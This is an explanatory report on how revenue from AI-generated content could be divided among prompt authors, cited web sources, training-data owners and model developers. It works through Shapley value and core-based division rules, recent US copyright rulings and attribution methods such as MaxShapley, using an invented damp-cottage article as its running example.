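# Dividing payment for AI-generated content among prompt authors, data sources and model developers

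## Who contributes to an AI-generated work and what a payment scheme must do

Generative AI systems produce articles, computer programs, songs and videos in response to a written request, called a prompt. Some of these works earn money through advertising, subscriptions or sales. The person who wrote the prompt, the people who made the text or images the system drew on, and the company that built the system can all claim to have contributed. According to *Market Design for AI* (Dai, Farboodi and colleagues, 2026), AI companies have so far taken most of the human-made material from the web without consent, payment or credit. Economists and computer scientists have begun to design schemes that would divide the money among the contributors.

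### One article and one dollar

The following case and its figures are invented. A woman who owns a damp stone cottage asks an AI writing service for an article on insulating old walls. She explains that cement plaster has already failed on the north side, rejects the first draft as too general, and asks for costs. The service searches the web and gives its language model three pages: a conservation charity's guide, a builder's blog post and a newspaper feature. The model writes the article, and the service publishes it on its own site and earns one dollar from the advertisements beside it.

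The woman is the prompt author. The charity, the builder and the newspaper are context sources, because their pages were in the model's context, the text it can draw on while it generates. The model's developer also has a claim. It ran the model over an enormous amount of text to set the model's parameters, the numbers that determine what it writes. The training-data owners, who hold the rights in much of that text and may number in the millions, have a claim too. The platform is the service that collects the dollar and pays it out. It may be the same company as the developer, or it may rent the model from a developer.

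The same person can be both a prompt author and a training-data owner. Wührl, Ruckdeschel and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models* that some writers who want payment for their own texts also use AI-generated art. They also separate creators from the publishers and hosting sites that distribute the work, and sometimes license it over the creators' protests. If a scheme pays a newspaper for a freelancer's feature, whether the freelancer receives any of the money depends on a contract that the platform has never seen.

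### Reading a page now and having learned from it earlier

Both context sources and training data shape the article, but the influence of context sources is easier to measure. The platform knows which three pages were in the context because it put them there, and it can rerun the request without the builder's post and compare the two articles. To do the same for a training document, the developer would have to retrain the model without it. Outsiders cannot do this at all, because commercial services do not disclose what they trained on. Wührl and colleagues describe attribution, which means estimating how much a given work affected a given output, as largely unsolved.

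A page can be both training data and context. Suppose the builder's post was also in the training data. The model may then have learned some of his advice about lime plaster and produce it even when the post is left out of the request, so running the request without the post can understate his contribution. A scheme that pays only for context would treat him as dispensable because the model had already learned from his work.

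Payment and credit are separate matters, and a contributor may care much more about one than the other. Wührl and colleagues observe that a blanket licence, one fee for the use of a whole catalogue, can meet some financial aims without anyone tracing particular sentences to particular works. But a builder can only become known for understanding damp walls if readers see his name on the advice. Some readers also want the names, to check a claim or to support the people behind it. A link is no substitute for payment, though, because a reader satisfied by the article may never click on it. A scheme designer must therefore ask which of the two a contributor wants before deciding how precisely to measure contributions, since payment may need only a rough total for the catalogue, while credit needs a source for the sentence.

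### The sum to divide

The sum to divide may not be the revenue from a single item, since many items have no revenue of their own. Advertising beside an article gives a figure for that article, but a subscription does not. If a subscriber pays $20 a month and sends 400 requests (invented figures again), the platform can count each request as five cents, even though one saved her a surveyor's fee and another asked for a synonym. *In-Context Credit Assignment via the Core* (Harris, Prasad and Trockman, 2026), which studies how to credit context sources, suggests that the value of an answer could include advertising revenue, a share of the user's fee spread over queries, or both. Alternatively, the platform can pool a month's revenue and divide it according to some measure of use. Pooling reduces the effect of chance events, such as a celebrity sharing one article, but it also makes the builder's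 income depend on how everyone else's pages did that month.

The platform could deduct its costs before dividing the revenue. The running cost of a single article is fairly easy to state, but the cost of training is harder because the developer paid it once, in advance, and has to spread it over every item the model will ever produce. The rule for spreading it is discretionary, and whoever sets the rule usually gains from a high figure. Sources therefore have a reason to prefer a smaller percentage of gross revenue to a larger percentage of profit.

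The hardest question is whether to subtract the value of what the model could have written without the pages. A model trained on many texts about old houses could have produced some article on damp walls with no search at all. Suppose that article would have earned 55 cents, and the builder's post deserves a fifth of whatever sum the platform divides. His payment then depends heavily on whether the platform subtracts the 55 cents before dividing.

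| Sum the platform divides (invented figures) | Size | The builder's fifth |
|---|---|---|
| All revenue from the article | $1.00 | 20 cents |
| Revenue after 30 cents of running costs | $0.70 | 14 cents |
| Revenue beyond what the model would have earned with no pages | $0.45 | 9 cents |

Subtracting the 55 cents, which seems fair to the developer, assumes answers to two disputed questions. First, it credits the extra 45 cents entirely to the three web pages, although that gain also required a model able to use them. Second, it treats the 55 cents as purely the developer's work, although the model could write about damp walls unaided only because its training data included people's writing on the subject. If those people have a claim to any payment, they have a claim on the 55 cents.

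In cooperative game theory, the mathematics of dividing what a group earns together, a coalition is any subset of the contributors. A value function gives the value that each coalition would have produced without the others, such as the charity's guide alone, or the guide and the blog post together. Harris and colleagues apply the idea to web search, where the value of a coalition of pages is the value of the answer the model would have given if it could draw only on those pages. That value may be a yes or no, such as whether the answer contained enough to settle the question, or a quantity such as user engagement. Several division rules use a value function. The Shapley value pays each contributor its average added value over all the orders in which contributors could join, and the least core makes the largest shortfall between any coalition's value and its total payment as small as possible.

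Harris and colleagues set the value of the full set of sources to one and the value of no sources to zero. This convention is sensible for comparing sources with each other, but applied to the cottage article it would give the whole dollar to the three pages and nothing to the woman or the developer. A platform that uses it therefore has to set the sources' joint share by some other means first. Most of the value function also has to be estimated, because the platform observes only that it published one article and earned one dollar. For a text answer, it can generate versions made with fewer sources and have another model grade them. For a video featuring several celebrities, it would have to release a new video with fewer of them and wait for the revenue, so in practice it would rely on a model that predicts how videos perform.

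### What a scheme may have to do

Designers ask for six properties, and few schemes have all of them. Each one below comes with a case from the cottage article.

*Voluntary participation* means that every party does at least as well by joining as by staying out. If the newspaper would have earned eight cents from readers of its own page, but the service's article keeps those readers away, a payment of three cents gives it no reason to join.

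*Budget balance* means that the payments add up exactly to the sum being divided. This rules out some attractive ideas, such as paying each contributor the value that would be lost without their contribution. Suppose the article would have been worthless without the charity's guide, and equally worthless without the newspaper feature. Paying them this way would give the charity and the newspaper a dollar each, but there is only one dollar to divide.

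*Stability* against groups leaving means that every coalition receives at least what it could have produced by itself. If the guide and the blog post alone would have supported an article worth 80 cents, and the scheme pays the two of them 50 cents together, they would earn more on their own. Harris and colleagues note that a division satisfying every coalition rarely exists, so they use the least core instead.

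*Truthful reporting* means that a party gains nothing by misstating what only it knows. A scheme lacks this property if, for example, the builder would accept five cents but ends up with more by telling the platform that he needs twelve. The platform also has private information, such as how much the article earned.

*Resistance to false names* means nobody can raise their total payment by appearing as several contributors or by submitting copies. A scheme that pays a flat amount per page in the context lacks this property. If the builder posts the same advice on three websites and the search returns all three, the builder is paid three times.

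*Reward for effort* means that better work pays enough extra to justify the effort. If the builder is paid the same for a month of testing plasters on a real wall as for rewording somebody else's page, he will probably reword the page next time. Dai and colleagues build their analysis around this property. In their model, a dominant AI buyer profits by paying creators too little to motivate the level of effort that would be best for society, even when creators hold strong rights in their work.

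Papers in this field often describe a scheme as "incentive-compatible" or "incentive-aligned", but these terms are meaningful only when the writer specifies which party and which behaviour they refer to. Harris and colleagues use "incentive-aligned" to refer to a group of creators deciding whether it is underpaid compared with what it could produce alone. Dai and colleagues study how hard an individual creator chooses to work. They propose an intermediary that bargains with the AI company on the creators' behalf and shares out the proceeds, and they show that it restores efficient effort if there is full information, meaning that nobody has private information. Neither result addresses lying or the use of false names.

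A stable payment scheme can still reward a contributor for splitting up his work. Suppose the article needs both the builder's post and the charity's guide, and is worth nothing if either is missing. No smaller group can earn anything alone, so every division of the dollar is stable. Where many divisions are equally stable, Harris and colleagues choose the most equal one, which gives each contributor 50 cents. Now the builder cuts his post into two halves on two sites, both of them necessary. The most equal stable division now gives each of the three pages a third, so the builder collects 67 cents. The scheme is still stable and still pays out exactly a dollar. It is incentive-compatible for coalitions deciding whether to leave, but not for the builder deciding how many names to use.

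### What each party can claim under US law

A payment scheme builds on whatever rights the parties already have, and in the United States those rights are unsettled. Copyright gives authors exclusive rights for a limited time, subject to fair use, which allows some copying without permission. Courts weigh the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, the amount taken and the effect on the market for the original. Dai and colleagues distinguish three questions: whether training on a work infringes its copyright, whether a model's output infringes copyright, and whether the output can itself be copyrighted and, if so, who holds the copyright.

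Two federal judges in California ruled on AI training two days apart in June 2025. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a suit by three authors against the developer of the Claude models, Judge William Alsup held that training on copyrighted books was fair use, but that building a general library out of pirated copies was not. Anthropic then settled, and in July 2026 another judge gave final approval to a payment of $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of more than 482,000 books, as ABC News' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026) reported. Authors or publishers had by then claimed about 91% of the books. Although the settlement transferred a very large sum to the people whose work Anthropic used, it is a poor guide to what training data is worth. The legal fault was the piracy, and the price per book did not depend on how much any book affected what Claude writes.

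In *Kadrey v. Meta*, thirteen authors sued Meta for training its Llama models on pirated books, and Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta. According to PayAuthors' *Kadrey v. Meta* (2026), he considered the use highly transformative, meaning that it put the books to a very different purpose, so the authors had to win decisively on harm to their market. They lacked evidence of that harm, but the judge stressed that a better factual record could have produced the opposite result. The law professor Contreras (2026) reads the opinion as holding that training is usually not fair use and that Meta won because of poor lawyering on the other side. Although the AI developer won on training in both rulings, they differ on nearly everything that would help predict the next case.

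Since then one appeals court, the Third Circuit, has ruled. On 29 September 2026 it decided against Ross Intelligence, a defunct start-up that had used summaries from Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' legal database, to train a rival search engine. *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the court found 2,243 of the summaries were protected by copyright. It also found Ross's use "minimally transformative, at best", because Ross and Westlaw both used the summaries to help researchers find law. Ross's system generated no text, and the court stressed that this was not a generative AI case. The reasoning may still apply to generative AI, since it depends on what the trained product is for and whether it replaces the original.

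The case to watch is the combined litigation against OpenAI and Microsoft in New York, which includes the suits by the Authors Guild and *The New York Times*. *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that the parties asked Judge Sidney Stein in September 2026 to decide fair use without a trial, and that he allowed 56 outside briefs on 6 November. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the publishers are asserting rights in 10.8 million works and that OpenAI quotes a US government brief in its defence. The ruling was still pending in November 2026.

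In January 2025 the US Copyright Office concluded, in the second part of its report *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence*, that prompts alone do not give users enough control over the output to make them its authors, at least with the technology then generally available. Users can still hold copyright in their own text that remains recognisable in the output, or in a creative selection, arrangement or modification of it. The woman with the cottage would own the paragraphs she wrote or substantially reworked, and probably nothing in the rest. The Office's view does not bind courts or stop a platform from paying her under a contract, but it does affect the dollar, because a rival site can copy the unprotected parts of the article and run its own advertisements beside them.

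Courts have not settled whether training is fair use, and the answer affects the design of a payment scheme mainly through voluntary participation. If they decide that it is, a training-data owner who refuses to join gets nothing and the work stays in the model. Any payment above zero then satisfies voluntary participation, and the developer, who holds the money at the start, has little reason to offer much more. If they decide that it is not, the developer needs the owner's agreement and must offer at least what the owner would lose by agreeing.

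## Choosing a rule for dividing the money

US copyright law may determine whether a platform needs a page owner's agreement, but it has no formula for splitting a dollar among three owners who have all agreed. Cooperative game theory has several formulas, which often produce similar splits but can differ on whether a page should earn anything.

Every formula starts from a value function v, where v(S) is the value of a coalition S of contributors and v(N), the value with all contributors present, is the sum to divide. In a simple example, the only contributors are context sources, and the platform has reserved one dollar for them.

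Two invented articles about damp walls draw on the same three pages. Pages A and B each explain why cement plaster fails on old stone, and either explanation would be enough. Only page C gives the cost of lime plaster. Readers of the *separable article* value each fact by itself, so the article earns 50 cents with one fact and a dollar with both. Readers of the *all-or-nothing article* need both facts to decide whether to replace their plaster, so the article earns a dollar with both and nothing otherwise.

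### Leave-one-out and the Shapley value

Leave-one-out pays a contributor i the amount by which value falls when the platform removes that contributor alone:

payment to i = v(N) − v(N without i)

Removing A from the separable article doesn't lower its value, because B still explains the failure of cement. Removing B doesn't lower it either, and removing C lowers it by 50 cents. Leave-one-out therefore pays A and B nothing and C 50 cents, which leaves half of the dollar undistributed. In *MaxShapley*, which proposes a fast way to credit the sources of AI search answers, Patel, Zhou and Fanti (2025) object that leave-one-out gives too little credit to sources that repeat each other and that its scores need not add up to the total. The scores can also add up to more than the total, as they did for the two indispensable pages in the cottage example.

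The Shapley value deals with overlap by averaging what each contributor adds over every order in which they could arrive:

payment to i = average over all orders of [v(contributors before i, plus i) − v(contributors before i)]

Within any one order the additions sum to v(N), so the averages do too. In the separable article C always adds 50 cents, and whichever of A and B arrives first adds the other 50, so A and B receive 25 cents each and C receives 50. In the all-or-nothing article, C arrives after at least one of A and B in four of the six possible orders and completes the article, adding the whole dollar. In the other two orders C arrives first, and whichever of A and B comes next adds the dollar. C therefore receives two thirds of the dollar, and A and B receive a sixth each.

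*Feature Attribution*, a set of Harvard lecture notes (Acharya and de Raaij, 2026), explains why to average over orders, even though averaging over coalitions may seem simpler. When the order is random, the group that a contributor joins is equally likely to have any size. Most coalitions of a large set contain about half its members, so a plain average over coalitions would give almost no weight to the very small and very large ones.

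Lloyd Shapley, the mathematician who introduced the rule in 1953, justified it by four axioms, and no other rule satisfies all of them:

- *Efficiency*: budget balance under another name.
- *Symmetry*: two contributors who would add the same value to every coalition receive the same payment.
- *Null player*: a contributor who never adds value to any coalition receives nothing.
- *Additivity*: if two value functions are added together, each contributor's payment is the sum of its payments under the two.

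The axioms alone determine the payments for the all-or-nothing article. The derivation uses three simpler articles, each worth a dollar: one needs A and C, one needs B and C, and one needs all three pages. By efficiency, symmetry and the null-player axiom, each dollar is split equally among the pages the article needs, so a page gets 50 cents from a two-page article and 33 cents from the three-page article. Whatever pages are available, the all-or-nothing article and the three-page article together earn the same amount as the two-page articles together. By additivity, each page must therefore receive the same total from both pairs. The two-page articles pay C a dollar in total, and A and B 50 cents each. Subtracting the 33 cents that each page gets from the three-page article leaves 67 cents for C and 17 cents each for A and B.

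### The core and the least core

The core is the set of divisions that balance the budget and are stable against groups leaving:

x(S) ≥ v(S) for every coalition S

Here x(S) is the total that the members of S receive. The all-or-nothing article has exactly one such division. A and C could produce the whole article without B, so they must receive the whole dollar between them, which leaves nothing for B. B and C could likewise produce it without A, so A also gets nothing and C receives the whole dollar.

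In the separable article the same two steps again leave A and B with nothing. But A alone could have earned 50 cents, so a division that pays A nothing is not in the core either, and the core is empty. The least core then makes the largest shortfall, e, as small as possible:

x(S) ≥ v(S) − e for every coalition S, with the smallest possible e

For the separable article, A must now receive at least 50 cents minus e. It can receive at most e, because B and C could have earned a dollar without it. Both conditions hold only if e is at least 25 cents, and at 25 cents the only possible division is 25, 25 and 50. Yan and Procaccia (2021), who argue for the core in *If You Like Shapley Then You'll Love the Core*, describe e as a subsidy. It is the smallest top-up per coalition that would remove any group's reason to leave.

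When several divisions have the smallest e, the egalitarian least core is the one with the most equal payments, measured by the smallest sum of squared payments.

| Rule (payments in cents, rounded) | Separable article: A, B, C | Largest shortfall | All-or-nothing article: A, B, C | Largest shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0, 0, 50 | 50 | 0, 0, 100 | 0 |
| Shapley value | 25, 25, 50 | 25 | 17, 17, 67 | 17 |
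| Core | none exists | – | 0, 0, 100 | 0 |
| Least core | 25, 25, 50 | 25 | 0, 0, 100 | 0 |

### When a stable division exists

Leave-one-out scores give a quick test for an empty core. In any core division, the participants other than i must together receive at least what they could produce without i, so i can receive at most its leave-one-out score. If these scores add up to less than the whole sum, no core division exists, though reaching the whole sum does not guarantee one. The scores add up to 50 cents for the separable article, so its core is empty. They add up to exactly a dollar for the all-or-nothing article, so the only possible core division pays each participant its leave-one-out score.

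Many AI answers either settle the question or do not, so their value is all or nothing. Harris and colleagues note that the core is then non-empty only if some contributor is indispensable. If the answer would still settle the question after losing any single page, every page has a leave-one-out score of zero, so no page can receive anything, yet there is a dollar to pay out. If one page is indispensable, paying it the whole dollar is stable. A search that returns five adequate pages on the same subject will therefore usually have an empty core.

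Contributions that strengthen each other have the opposite effect. A value function is supermodular if a contributor adds at least as much to a larger group as to any smaller group inside it. In that case, if contributors join one at a time in any order, paying each what it adds on joining gives a stable division. For any coalition S, each member joins a group that includes all the members of S who joined earlier, so it adds at least as much as it would have added to those members alone. The payments to S therefore total at least v(S). The Shapley value averages these divisions over all orders, and an average of stable divisions is stable, so the Shapley value is in the core.

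Yan and Procaccia go further and say that for such games the Shapley value is the same as the most equal division in the core, but the two can differ. Suppose A alone could earn 20 cents, B alone nothing, and the two together a dollar. The Shapley value pays A 60 cents and B 40. Any division of the dollar that gives A at least 20 cents is in the core, so the most equal one pays them 50 cents each.

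Supermodularity fails when sources overlap. In the separable article, A adds 50 cents if the context is empty and nothing if B is already there. Yan and Procaccia observe the same pattern in training a model to classify data, where each further example usually adds less than the one before. Pages that a search engine picks because they all match one query are likely to overlap too, although an article that combines a survey, a price list and a building code may well be worth more than the three sources' separate values added together.

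### When many divisions are equally stable

A platform can also have too many stable divisions. Suppose three pages are worth a dollar together, any two support a comparison worth 33 cents, and a single page is worth nothing. Each pair must then receive at least 33 cents, which only requires that no page receive more than 67. An equal split is stable, and so is a split of 67, 33 and 0 cents.

The least core has the same problem. It usually determines the size of the largest shortfall but not the payments, and the choice among possible payments can matter a lot. Kera, Yamauchi and Nagarajan (2026) give an example in *Rethinking Least-Core Computation in Contextual-Distractor Games*. Four useful contributors add 6, 8, 12 and 14 to any group. Two others, which they call distractors, add 5 each, but their presence removes a bonus of 60 that the four useful ones would otherwise earn together.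 All six together produce 50, while the four useful ones alone would produce 100.

| Contributor | Shapley value | Least core, as the solver returned it | Least core, equal as possible | Least core, nucleolus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful, adds 6 | 7 | 6 | 17.5 | 13.5 |
| Useful, adds 8 | 9 | 8 | 17.5 | 15.5 |
| Useful, adds 12 | 13 | 12 | 17.5 | 19.5 |
| Useful, adds 14 | 15 | 44 | 17.5 | 21.5 |
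| Distractor | 3 | 5 | −10 | −10 |
| Distractor | 3 | −25 | −10 | −10 |
| Largest shortfall | 56 | 30 | 30 | 30 |

The three least-core columns are equally stable by the least core's measure, yet the contributor who adds 14 receives anywhere from 17.5 to 44. The equal-as-possible division does not reflect any differences between the useful contributors, but the nucleolus does. It makes the largest shortfall as small as possible, then the second largest, and so on, which always leaves a single division. It would be the more principled tie-break, but Yan and Procaccia prove that even approximating it can require the values of a number of coalitions that grows exponentially with the number of contributors.

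The Shapley column shows a weakness of averaging. A distractor adds value in most of the orders, so it receives a positive payment even though the finished work would be worth twice as much without the pair. An out-of-date price list might be a distractor if it helps a model that has no other prices but confuses one that already has current prices. Nagarajan, Yamauchi and Kera (2026) tested the effect on images in *Seeing Through Distractions*. They put a red marker on every dog picture and some of the cat pictures in a training set, so that the marker lowered the model's cat score when the whole cat was visible. Shapley-style methods often gave the marker more credit for the cat score than the least core did.

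A payment scheme cannot easily use the negative figures, because a platform can hardly charge websites for unhelpful content. Harris and colleagues allow only payments of zero or more. With that restriction, the least core in the example above pays the distractors nothing, and the largest shortfall rises to 50. Any split of the 50 among the four useful contributors is then equally stable, even one that gives it all to the contributor who adds 6. The tie-breaking rule therefore determines the split, and the equal-as-possible rule gives each useful contributor 12.5.

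### Should a replaceable page earn anything?

The core and the Shapley value differ mainly over A and B in the all-or-nothing article. The article needs only one of them, and either will do. A and B get nothing under the core and 17 cents each under the Shapley value.

Harris and colleagues prefer the least core because they want to protect creators' incentives. They point out that the Shapley value is generally not an equilibrium, whereas the least core minimises the incentive of any group to break away. Yan and Procaccia similarly argue that payments meant to work in a competitive market should give every coalition at least its market value. Under the Shapley value, A and C together receive 83 cents, though they could produce an article that earns a dollar without B. C could offer A 20 cents and keep 80, leaving both better off. B could then offer to take A's place for 10 cents. The bidding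 stops when the replaceable page earns nothing, which is also what it receives under the core.

This argument counts only what a group can produce and ignores that A and B can together prevent the article, though neither can alone. If one publisher owned both pages, it would be as necessary as C, and both the Shapley value and the equal-as-possible core division would pay it 50 cents. With separate owners, the two pages together earn nothing under the core and 33 cents under the Shapley value. The owners therefore have a reason to merge under both rules, but they gain less from merging under the Shapley value.

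The bidding story also assumes that A and B already exist. Once a page is online, its owner may accept any payment above zero. But an owner who expects to earn nothing whenever somebody else covers the same topic has little reason to write the next page, and if both owners think this way, C has nobody to work with. Some duplication is waste, and a platform might want less of it, but it would not want to lose the last page that explains why cement fails.

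The payments also depend on whether the second explanation really is worthless. Suppose readers trust the article more when two independent pages agree, so that it earns 90 cents with one explanation and a dollar with both. The core now allows A and B up to 10 cents each, and the division that is as equal as possible pays them exactly that. The Shapley payment rises only from 17 cents to 18. A small change in the value function can therefore decide whether a replaceable page earns anything under the core, which is a concern when the platform can only estimate that function.

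### The case for Shapley's axioms

Few people object to efficiency, symmetry or the null-player axiom, and the equal-as-possible least core satisfies all three. It fails additivity, but Yan and Procaccia do not consider this a serious loss. Researchers who estimate the value of training data usually defend additivity by saying that scores for single test questions should add up to the score for the whole test. Yan and Procaccia reply that one can define the game on the whole test instead.

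That reply is weaker when the scores are payments, because somebody has to choose the accounting period. For example, a platform might have the all-or-nothing article and a second article that earns a dollar only if both A and B are present, whether or not C is. If the platform settles each article separately by the equal-as-possible least core, C receives a dollar and A and B receive 50 cents each. If it pools the two articles and settles once a month, any two pages could have earned one dollar and all three earned two, so the same rule pays each page 67 cents. C loses 33 cents only because the accounting period changed. Under the Shapley value, each page receives 67 cents either way. This is because the Shapley value is additive, which prevents a platform from moving money between contributors by changing the accounting period.

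The Shapley value is also better for encouraging effort, because improving a page does not lower its author's payment, whereas under a core division it can. Suppose there are two how-to guides, D and E, and two price sheets, F and G. Either guide and either price sheet together make a section worth 50 cents, and each sheet can serve only one guide, so the four pages earn a dollar. The most equal core division pays 25 cents for each page. The author of F then extends the price sheet so that it can serve both guides. D, E and F can now produce the dollar by themselves, so a core division must pay G nothing. D and G can still produce a section worth 50 cents, so D must receive 50 cents, and so must E by the same argument. That uses up the dollar, so the payment for F falls from 25 cents to nothing even though its author improved it.

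In this example, improving F made G redundant, and the redundant G would work for nothing, so F has to compete with a free alternative. The example takes its structure from Izquierdo and Rafels's *Coalitionally Monotonic Set-solutions for Cooperative TU Games*, which uses it to prove a general result. With four or more contributors, no rule that picks from the core whenever there is one can guarantee that a group's members never lose when only their own group becomes more valuable. The economist H. Peyton Young had proved a version for five or more contributors in 1985. Under the Shapley value, F's payment rises from 25 cents to 29 and G's falls to 12.5. The Shapley value never penalises a group's members in this way, because when only their group's value rises, they add more by completing that group and the same as before in every other case. Izquierdo and Rafels quote the game theorist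 Michael Maschler's conclusion that anyone who considers this guarantee essential, say because it provides incentives, should sometimes discard the core.

Both sides appeal to incentives, but the core concerns a group's incentive to leave, while the monotonicity result concerns its members' incentive to improve their work.

### When sources cannot leave and produce alone

The incentive argument for the core depends on a coalition being able to leave and collect v(S). Owners of pages used in an AI search can rarely do this, because v(S) is the value of an answer that the platform's language model would have written. If the builder and the charity left together with their two pages about damp walls, they would be without the model and its users, and would collect only what their own sites earn.

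Suppose the platform joins the game for the separable article, so that no coalition earns anything without it and the whole dollar is divided among the platform and the three pages. The core is no longer empty. It contains every division in which A and B receive nothing, C receives between 0 and 50 cents, and the platform keeps the rest. Paying all three sources nothing is therefore stable. The core seemed to protect creators because the game left out the owner of the model.

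Sources can still withhold their pages. Patel and colleagues note that infrastructure companies now let websites block AI crawlers or charge them for each visit. But blocking is a different threat from producing alone. When a source blocks the crawler, the platform loses the value the page added to the answer, which is the leave-one-out score, and the source gains only the readers who return to its own site. In the separable article, the platform would lose nothing if A alone blocked the crawler, but 50 cents if A and B both did. The least core is the wrong tool for predicting who will block, because v(S) measures neither the damage a group can do by blocking nor the income it would have afterwards.

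The core requires that no group could do better by leaving together. Such a departure would be a real threat if a rival service had an equally good model, wanted the same pages and would pass on their full value. Collective licensing could make this more likely, since one organisation can move thousands of pages at once. Until then, a platform that wants to keep its sources should check voluntary participation, which is much simpler than checking every coalition.

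Yan and Procaccia had a more favourable setting in mind, in which vendors sell training data and can decline to supply it. Even there, Benmerzoug and de Benito Delgado (2023), who replicated the original experiments in *[Re] If you like Shapley, then you'll love the core*, question whether stability against leaving matters in machine learning at all. Their more damaging objection also applies to the Shapley value. The values of individual data points tend to cluster around zero, with only the extremes clearly different, and a second run can reorder many of them. These values can identify the best and worst data, but they are of very little use for deciding what everyone in between should earn.

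Even if leaving is not a credible threat, stability can still be defended as a standard of fairness, under which each group should get at least what it could have made on its own. The evidence on whether people share this standard is mixed. Yan and Procaccia cite studies in which the core predicted how people divided payments in market settings and the Shapley value had "weaker empirical support". In *Fairness through the Lens of Cooperative Game Theory*, de Clippel and Rozen (2020) asked impartial observers to divide money among people whose contributions complemented or replaced each other, and found that a mix of equal division and the Shapley value described the choices well. The two findings are compatible, since people bargaining for their own money may settle on a division that a bystander would not choose for them. In the all-or-nothing article, an even mix of equal division and the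 Shapley value would pay C 50 cents and A and B 25 cents each, which is further from the core than the Shapley value is.

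## Measuring the contribution of sources the model reads while answering

The division rules require a value for every coalition of sources. For text answers, a platform can run experiments to estimate the values it never observes.

### Answering again with fewer sources

The basic procedure is to generate an answer from every subset of the sources, have a judge model score each answer, and use the scores as the value function in a division rule. *Fair Document Valuation in LLM Summaries via Shapley Values* (Ye and Yoganarasimhan, 2025) applies this to Amazon product reviews. The researchers wrote two questions about each of 24 products and retrieved the eight most relevant reviews for each question. OpenAI's GPT-4o summarised each of the 255 non-empty subsets of those eight reviews, then scored each summary four times, from 0 to 10, for how much relevant information it covered.

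One question was about the quality of a wireless controller. A review that contrasted it with a faulty one from eBay had the highest Shapley value, 1.83 points, and a review that mainly praised the quick delivery had the lowest, 0.17. The eight values add up to 9 points, so an equal split would have given each review 1.125.

The model fees came to about $1.30 per question, and each additional source doubles the number of subsets. Thirty-two sources form about 4.3 billion subsets, so at the same price per subset, dividing the credit for a single answer would cost about $22 million. Ye and Yoganarasimhan put the price of a small open model at about 1.6% of GPT-4o's, at which the calculation would still cost about $350,000.

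Researchers therefore estimate the Shapley value from a sample of subsets. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) uses a rule of thumb of ten model calls per document, or 320 calls for 32 documents. One step of its calculation assumes that the documents are independent, which the paper acknowledges is unrealistic for documents that answer the same query. Ye and Yoganarasimhan instead make use of the overlap by grouping reviews with similar meanings, computing exact Shapley values for the groups, and splitting each group's value equally among its members. The resulting payments were off by 12% on average with 60% of the computation needed to try every subset, and by 26% with 2% of it.

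They compare this with two rules that need almost no computation. An equal split was off by 158% on average, and a split by each review's relevance to the question was off by 32%. The 158% is misleadingly high because percentage errors become very large for reviews worth almost nothing, such as the one about quick delivery. In points, the two rules did about equally badly, with average errors of 0.33 and 0.34 on reviews worth 1.08 on average.

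A platform can also measure the sources' value on only a random sample of the month's questions and pay each source in proportion to its average value in the sample. This suits a newspaper that appears in thousands of answers. A specialist page that helps with three questions a month will usually miss the sample and earn nothing, but if the sample does include one of the three, the page will earn far more than its share that month.

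### Scoring each source against the finished answer

MaxShapley, the method that Patel and colleagues propose, never regenerates the answer. It starts from the finished answer and the sources, and has four steps:

1. A model splits the answer into key points and drops any that repeat each other.
2. The model scores how well each source supports each key point, from 0 for no support to 1 for complete support.
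3. The value of a coalition on a key point is the best score among its members, and its total value is the average over the key points.
4. A short calculation finds each source's Shapley value on each key point, and the source's payment is the average of these.

Only the first two steps need a model. An answer with ten key points and 32 sources needs 320 scores, and doubling the sources only doubles the scores.

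Suppose two sources support a key point with invented scores of 0.6 and 0.9. If the weaker source is counted first, it adds 0.6 and the stronger one adds 0.3. If the stronger source is counted first, it adds 0.9 and the weaker one adds nothing. Averaged over the two orders, the weaker source contributes 0.3 and the stronger one 0.6.

Sorting the scores gives the same result without going through the orders. Either source could supply the first 0.6 of support, so they share it equally and get 0.3 each. Only the stronger source can supply the remaining 0.3, so it keeps all of that. With m sources sorted from the lowest score, v₁, to the highest, vₘ, the source in position r receives:

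v₁/m + (v₂ − v₁)/(m − 1) + … + (vᵣ − vᵣ₋₁)/(m − r + 1)

If a third source with a score of 0.3 joined the other two, all three would share the first 0.3, and the payments would be 0.1, 0.25 and 0.55.

The calculation is this simple because MaxShapley assumes that the value of each key point doesn't depend on the others. For the invented articles about damp walls, it pays pages A, B and C 25, 25 and 50 cents whether or not readers need both the explanation and the cost. If readers do need both, the Shapley values are about 17, 17 and 67 cents.

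*Paying for Information, Not for Clicks* (Mobius, Braghieri and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the choice of value function can affect the division of credit, using AI answers to 1,974 search queries about the conflict between Iran and the United States in June 2026. Switching from a value function that counts every cited fact separately to one that gives value only to a complete answer moved 19.6% of the money from some publishers to others.

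MaxShapley also adds no value for a second source that confirms a point the first one fully supports. Patel and colleagues describe a variant that does. If a second source adds a fifth to the value of the support the two share, sources scoring 0.6 and 0.9 receive 0.36 and 0.66. They warn that this bonus is misleading when the second source merely copies the first.

### How well MaxShapley's scores agree with people and with full enumeration

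Patel and colleagues tested MaxShapley on three sets of questions. Those in HotPotQA and MuSiQUE require combining facts from several Wikipedia pages, while MS MARCO is a collection of web search queries. For each of 295 questions, two people marked which of six candidate sources were relevant. The main tests used GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model.

To compare MaxShapley with the human labels, the researchers took as many of its top-scoring sources as people had marked relevant, then divided the number of sources on both lists by the number on either. This measure averaged 0.88 on MuSiQUE, where 1 is perfect agreement. Developers charge for text in units called tokens, and MaxShapley used 5.4% as many as trying all the subsets. Kernel SHAP, the best sampling method they tried, needed about 15 times as many tokens as MaxShapley to do as well.

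Agreement was lower on harder questions. The 100 MuSiQUE questions in the main test mostly required two steps of reasoning. On the full set of 2,417 questions, some of which required up to five steps, average agreement fell but stayed above 0.70.

MaxShapley also ranked sources in roughly the same order as full enumeration on HotPotQA and MuSiQUE, with a rank correlation above 0.5, but the correlation was weaker on MS MARCO. If no sources tie, a correlation of 0.5 means that the two methods agree on the order of three in four pairs of sources. Full enumeration is an imperfect standard, however. It agreed with the human labels less well than MaxShapley did on HotPotQA and MS MARCO, even though its judge could see the correct answer wherever the dataset supplied one.

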